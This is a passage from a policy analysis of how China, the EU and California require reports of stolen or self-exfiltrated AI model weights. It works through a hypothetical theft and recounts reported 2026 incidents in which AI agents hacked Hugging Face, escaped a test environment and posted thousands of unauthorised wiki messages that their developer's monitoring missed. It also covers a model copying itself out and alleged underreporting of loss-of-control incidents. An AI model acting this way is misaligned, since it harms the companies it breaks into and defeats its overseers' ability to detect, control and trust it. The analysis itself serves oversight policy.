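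The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Microsoft has disclosed one such intrusion, by a Russian state group, which began in late November 2023. Microsoft, which sells security software, detected it roughly seven weeks later, on 12 January 2024. That is much longer than Mandiant's median.

The main criminal case concerns a Google engineer, Linwei Ding. According to the US indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights. Google noticed further uploads in December 2023, and Ding told an investigator he had wanted a record of his own work.

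Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. This led Google to search its logs of his network activity, which had recorded the earlier uploads. The first was by then some 19 months old. The FBI searched his home in January 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. A set of weights is much larger than these documents, so the same method would have been harder to use, though an employee with legitimate access might have found another.

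No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to have become public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found none by December 2025. Alper's Reuters article from autumn 2026, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, was slightly less categorical, saying that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights were known.

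This is decent evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model and published it, since people would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against secret thefts. A state could secretly use a stolen model for years, and a developer that discovered the theft might have no duty to make it public.

### How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems provide recent evidence about who notices an intrusion, though none was a confirmed theft of weights. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July, Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, before it could identify the attacker. According to the legal commentary published by Mondaq, OpenAI says it became aware of the problem only after that disclosure. OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own.

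James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relays a report that OpenAI took ten days to inform Hugging Face. If the ten days began on 11 July, at least half of them passed before OpenAI, by its own account, knew that anything had happened. Under a rule that counts from awareness, those days would not count toward the deadline. After learning of the breach, OpenAI communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, whose story appears in Business Standard as *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

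Hugging Face's detection of its break-in is fairly encouraging for a developer worried about outside thieves. Its systems used an AI model to pick out suspicious events in server logs, and connecting several of these events exposed the break-in, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. The company then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. An attack that active leaves a lot of evidence, whereas a patient human spy might leave only a handful of log entries.

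Speed also makes detection harder. People familiar with the attack told the reporters that the models did in hours what would usually take a talented hacker a couple of weeks. A security team that reviews its logs every Monday could miss the entire operation. Detection would have to be automatic, and someone would have to be available on weekends to respond to alarms.

OpenAI's failure to notice is more relevant to self-exfiltration. A model that copies its own weights acts from inside its developer's network, as these models did at first, and its activity may look like its assigned work. The developer is then both responsible for the model, as OpenAI was, and the victim, as Hugging Face was, so it may have no outside company to alert it.

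OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for much longer on the German-language wiki, where they left about 18,000 posts in two months. OpenAI's own monitoring and the EU's AI Office both missed them, according to The Next Web, and outside researchers found them. Reuters established that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode weeks before they said anything publicly.

The wiki is only a loose guide to how a developer would notice stolen weights, because text takes up far less space than model weights. If every post had contained 10 kilobytes, all 18,000 would have totalled 180 megabytes, less than one five-thousandth the size of a 1-terabyte model. Messages on this scale could easily stay under a limit on outbound traffic that would expose the theft of a model. But the episode shows that a developer can miss its own agents' unauthorised communication for months, even when the results are on a public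 website.

Public authorities did no better. In August 2026, before the wiki became known, The Next Web pointed out that the companies involved had disclosed every known agent incident themselves and that no regulator had caught one. This is unsurprising, since regulators have no general view of a developer's internal traffic. A quiet theft of weights would be at least as hard for them to detect.

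### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress sent two letters in 2026 to try to get some of this information directly. In April, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about Chinese espionage. They asked how many people have privileged access to weights and whether each company believes it can protect the weights from Chinese attackers (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026).

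The senators also asked each company to describe its policy on notifying the US government if it detected or suspected that a foreign-linked actor had accessed or copied its weights, or to explain why it had no such policy. They separately asked the same about cases where a model itself tried to take weights out. They requested answers by 26 May. The senators would have had less reason to ask about company policy if federal law already imposed a clear duty to report.

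Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, went further in letters dated 30 September. He asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defences. Alper reported that Khanna warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile group could endanger humanity.

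Full answers would give Congress a count of both failed attempts and successful thefts, which none of the three reporting regimes now provides. The count would leave out any attempts the companies had not noticed. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, and Khanna, as a member of the minority party, could not subpoena them on his own.

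## One theft under the three regimes: who is told, and when

Suppose an outsider breaks into a developer's servers on day 0 and copies the weights of a model that the developer already sells. The developer notices the theft on day 30. On day 200 somebody uses the copy to hack a warehouse robot, which breaks a worker's leg. On day 210 the developer traces the attack to the stolen copy.

We assume for now that all three regimes cover this developer. It trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, signed the EU's Code of Practice and runs an online service in China. Few if any real companies fit that description.

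### Three deadlines for one theft

| Regime | What starts the period | Report due | First recipient | Compared with the injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The developer notices the theft and grades it relatively major or higher | Day 30, within four hours | Provincial branch of the CAC | 170 days before |
| EU | The developer notices the theft, if the Code can require reports of thefts that have hurt nobody | Day 35 | AI Office | 165 days before |
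| California | The developer learns that the theft led to an injury | Day 225 | Cal OES | 25 days after |

It is unclear whether an automatic alarm alone starts China's four-hour reporting period. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that on 20 September 2026 OpenAI detected an agent's escape from its test environment within minutes, but that the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If an alarm like that starts the Chinese period, a similar delay would use up half of it.

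Even if the developer graded the theft as only "general", it would have to tell the local police about the break-in by day 31.

In the EU, if the theft stayed unresolved, the developer would send the AI Office five more four-weekly updates before the worker's injury, the last by day 175. A broken leg is probably "serious harm to a person's health", so the developer would have to report the injury separately by day 225, the same day as in California. It would have to report a bruise in California but not in the EU.

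If a court decided that theft alone is not a serious incident, the European deadline for the theft would move from day 35 to day 215. The theft would then be reportable only because it had seriously injured somebody, which the developer learns on day 210. The AI Office might hear sooner through an updated Model Report, but that update has no fixed date. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires an update at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models, but exempts a model whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. A theft changes none of these in the developer's own copy.

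California's report is due 190 days after the EU's. If the developer learns on day 210 that the attacker is about to strike again and could kill someone, it must warn the police or another suitable authority by day 211. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a report on a sufficiently dangerous theft by day 33. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Newsom should have accepted the original draft, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

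### If the developer notices late, or never

If the developer notices the theft sooner, the Chinese and European deadlines come sooner. California's deadline does not change, because it depends on when the developer learns of the injury.

| When the developer learns of the theft | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 6 | Day 225 |
| Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 35 | Day 225 |
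| Day 196 | Day 196 | Day 201 | Day 225 |
| Day 210, from police investigating the attack | Day 210 | Day 215 | Day 225 |
| Never | No report due | No report due | No report due |

A developer whose improved monitoring detected the theft on day 1 would therefore not have to warn California any earlier, though it could choose to. In the EU, a developer that notices the theft after day 195 can meet its deadline and still report after the injury.

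If the developer never notices the theft and nobody tells it, none of the three reporting periods starts. Other people can still report what they know. California's portal accepts reports from the public. China's Measures encourage organisations and individuals to report significant incidents, and the CAC runs a hotline, 12387, for this purpose. Signatories to the EU's Code must help users and other outsiders report serious incidents to the developer or the AI Office by telling them about any direct reporting channels.

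The warehouse's owner could use any of these channels, but it would be reporting only a hacked robot, because it has no way of knowing that anyone stole a model. The report would be most useful if it reached the developer with some of the attacker's prompts or code. The developer could then search its records for a customer who had made similar requests. If it found none, it would have reason to suspect that somebody was running a private copy.

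The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. A signatory that ignored a forum post offering its weights for sale might break this commitment even though the five-day period had not started. SB 53 has no comparable duty to search.

### Six variations on the theft

The table below changes one fact at a time and shows whether the theft is reportable on day 30, before the injury. "Reportable" means reportable to Cal OES, the AI Office or the CAC.

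To keep the table simple, the Chinese column assumes a model important enough that any real incident involving its weights would be graded relatively major or higher. The European column assumes that the developer has signed the Code. It marks the duty to report as disputed for every completed theft, because the AI Act's list of harms doesn't include theft, and quotes the words that each changed fact makes relevant.

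| What happened | California | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider copies a released model | Not reportable: "results in death or bodily injury" | Disputed: "serious harm to property" | Reportable: "cyberattacks" |
| An insider copies it | Not reportable: "results in death or bodily injury" | Disputed: "unauthorised actor" | Reportable: "human actions" |
| An employee leaks it by accident | Not reportable: "results in death or bodily injury" | Disputed: "from their secure storage" | Reportable: "human actions" |
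| The model copies itself out | Disputed: "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed: "serious harm to property" | Reportable: "not limited to" |
| An intruder reaches the weights but copies nothing | Not reportable: "results in death or bodily injury" | Disputed: "access or transfer" | Disputed: "harm to networks, information systems, or data" |
| The defences stop an intruder before the weights | Not reportable: "access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" | Not reportable: "near miss" | Not reportable: "resulting in harm" |
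| An outsider copies an unreleased model | Not reportable: "results in death or bodily injury" | Disputed: "before they are placed on the market" | Reportable: "build, operate, or provide services through networks" |

The Chinese phrases come from the English version published by China Law Library, so a Chinese court might give them a slightly different meaning.

A developer could argue that an employee with permission to open the weights file is not an "unauthorised actor" under the Code. The argument is weak if the employee takes a copy home, because permission to work with a file doesn't normally include permission to remove it. It is stronger if the employee only opened the file out of curiosity.

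Self-exfiltration is the only case in the table that might be reportable in California on day 30. If the model had deceived its developer and the developer accepted that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the report would be due on day 45. In the EU, the model would clearly be "involved" in a self-exfiltration, so the only remaining question would be harm. The Chinese definition of an incident lists causes but is "not limited to" them, so there is no need to decide whether a model that copies itself counts as faulty software.

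An intruder might alter the weights without copying them. In China, altering them harms the developer's data, so the disputed case becomes reportable. In California, an alteration is reportable only after an injury, but the developer is much more likely to connect an injury to altered weights than to copied ones. If the altered model gives a customer dangerous instructions, the conversation takes place on the developer's servers and may be in its logs, whereas the developer has no such record of conversations with a stolen copy.

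A developer does not have to tell any of the three authorities about a break-in that its defences stopped in time. At most, it might have to revise its Model Report in the EU or report to China's industry ministry. But a developer that cut off a transfer halfway should not rely on the "not reportable" entry for either the EU or California, because the intruder had already reached the weights.

If the stolen model has not been released, California may be the only Western authority entitled to a report. After the injury, the developer must report the theft to Cal OES by day 225, but it could argue that the EU's rules do not apply because it has never placed the model on the market. If the thief published the model, that would not obviously defeat this argument, because the thief is not acting for the developer.

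The injury also makes the other thefts by humans in the table reportable in California by day 225. It probably makes the accidental leak reportable too. A failed attempt remains unreportable because it gave nobody a copy to use.

### Which developers the regimes cover

Most developers answer to only one or two of the three authorities. The table covers the original theft by an outsider and assumes the Code's five-day deadline is valid.

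| Developer | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, selling in Europe but not in China | Not covered | Day 35 | Day 225 |
| Chinese, serving only China | Day 30 | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Chinese, also selling in Europe | Day 30 | Day 35 if it signed the Code, otherwise "without undue delay" | Probably not covered, unless it does business in California |

The American developer must report the theft to the EU almost 200 days before it must report it to California, even if its headquarters and servers are there. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal body. If a defence contract forbade the developer to tell anyone outside the federal government about a theft of the model it supplied, the developer might have no duty to report to Cal OES, even after the injury.

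Whether SB 53 covers Chinese developers is less certain than the table suggests. The law's definition of a frontier developer does not mention location, so read literally it covers a laboratory in Hangzhou that has never had a Californian customer. A court would probably reject that reading, because Californian courts presume that a state law does not apply to events outside the state unless legislators clearly meant it to. The state would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business or property in California.

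The argument is stronger against a Chinese company that sells access to Californians. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier developer, but location is not among the factors SB 53 requires the department to consider.

A company that serves only China has not placed its model on the EU market, so the AI Act does not require it to report the theft to the AI Office, even if the thief later uses the copy against Europeans. For a Chinese company that sells in both the EU and California, the computing thresholds can also matter. The EU's is lower, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally fall under the EU's rules but not California's.

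### Why China's rule would not cover an American victim

The American developer that does not sell in China neither runs a network there nor provides services through one, so the Reporting Measures do not cover it. It does not have to report the theft to the CAC, even if the thief is a Chinese citizen who works for a Chinese company and keeps the copy in Shanghai.

The company that received the copy would not have to report it either. It does run a network in China, but nothing has harmed its own systems or data. (It would also have obvious reasons to keep quiet.)

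The CAC could hear of the theft indirectly if the thief had hacked a Chinese university and used its servers to hide the source of the attack. The university might have to report the break-in, but it might not know that an American company's weights had passed through its servers.

If the thief took the copy from the servers of a Chinese partner that had licensed the model from the American developer, the partner would have to report the theft if it was serious enough. The Measures do not oblige the partner to tell the developer, but their contract might.

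### What each authority may do with a report

Cal OES receives the report on day 225 and must review it, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand more information, order the developer to improve its security or search for the thief. Its cybersecurity centre can warn some possible victims through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a network for sharing information about cyber threats. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers free membership of the network to the state's public bodies. A county hospital could therefore receive a warning, but a privately owned warehouse would not qualify for free membership.

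California's Attorney General can do more, and does not have to wait for a report under SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, although Cal OES had said the hack did not meet the Act's reporting threshold. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties, which according to IBTimes UK would be $2,500 per violation against each of the two defendants.

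The Attorney General might be able to bring a similar lawsuit over stolen weights before anybody was hurt, but would have to show that careless security endangered the public. No court has yet ruled on this theory, and an order to improve security would not affect the copy the thief already had.

The case suggests how much an investigation can reveal. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The allegations are unproven, and not all of the 80-plus incidents were successful attacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, while the company says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

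So an investigator with the power to ask questions can learn of incidents a company has kept from the public. But Bonta's office announced its investigation in September (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*), about two months after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. An undisclosed theft of weights would give the office no such reason to investigate.

In the EU, the Commission can request documents and evaluate the model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can also ask the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawing the official version would not affect the thief's copy, but it could protect customers if the thief was using that copy to work out attacks on the public service.

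Neither the AI Office nor Cal OES is a police force. The AI Office could ask national police to look for the thief, but it must handle the report under the AI Act's confidentiality rules. Any public warning would probably have to leave out the developer's trade secrets, which might include how the thief got in.

The police are most likely to receive a report in China, where the developer must tell them about suspected crimes. The provincial CAC must also inform the relevant local agencies. Under Article 10 of the Measures, officials who fail to follow the reporting rules can be punished. SB 53 and the Code contain no equivalent penalty for officials who receive reports.

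The same article sets heavier penalties if a company's late, missing or false report causes significant harm. In the example, a developer that hid the theft on day 30 would risk a heavier penalty after day 200 if the authorities concluded that a timely report could have prevented the injury. That would be hard to prove because it depends on what the police could have done with the report.

### Whether another government hears of it

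SB 53 allows but does not require Cal OES to send a report to certain bodies, which include the US federal government but no foreign authorities. If the warehouse were in Rotterdam, the developer would still have to report the injury to California, because SB 53 does not limit where the injury happens. The Dutch authorities would have to rely on the US federal government to pass the information on, or on the developer's separate report to the AI Office.

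In their Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and her co-authors expect many governments to want incident reports when AI models cause serious harm within their borders. SB 53 provides for that only if the harm occurs in California. Of the three regimes, only the EU's expressly lets the authority share confidential reports with foreign regulators. Sharing is optional and requires a confidentiality agreement.

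If the victim is an American developer, the AI Office would know about the theft on day 35, but the FBI, which is better placed to pursue a thief in the United States, might not. The developer could call the FBI, and many would. If it did not, the FBI would depend on the Commission having a suitable agreement with the American government and choosing to use it.

The Reporting Measures set out how Chinese agencies inform one another but do not provide for informing foreign governments. The CAC could presumably inform them if China's leaders wanted it to. A Chinese developer that also sells in Europe would need to report to both the Chinese and European authorities, because a report to one may not reach the other.

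Filing both reports could be difficult because Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is debatable whether the ban covers the AI Office, which is a regulator, or whether a short description of a theft counts as stored data. A cautious company might still ask for permission first. If Chinese officials took longer than five days to answer, the company would have to choose between missing the European deadline and risking a penalty in China.

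If the victim is a Chinese developer that serves only China, the CAC may be the only one of the three authorities to receive a report. Suppose the thief sells the copy to a criminal in Europe, who uses it against the warehouse in Rotterdam. The CAC would have known about the theft since day 30. The Dutch police would be investigating a hacked robot, and none of the three regimes would require anyone to tell them about the theft.
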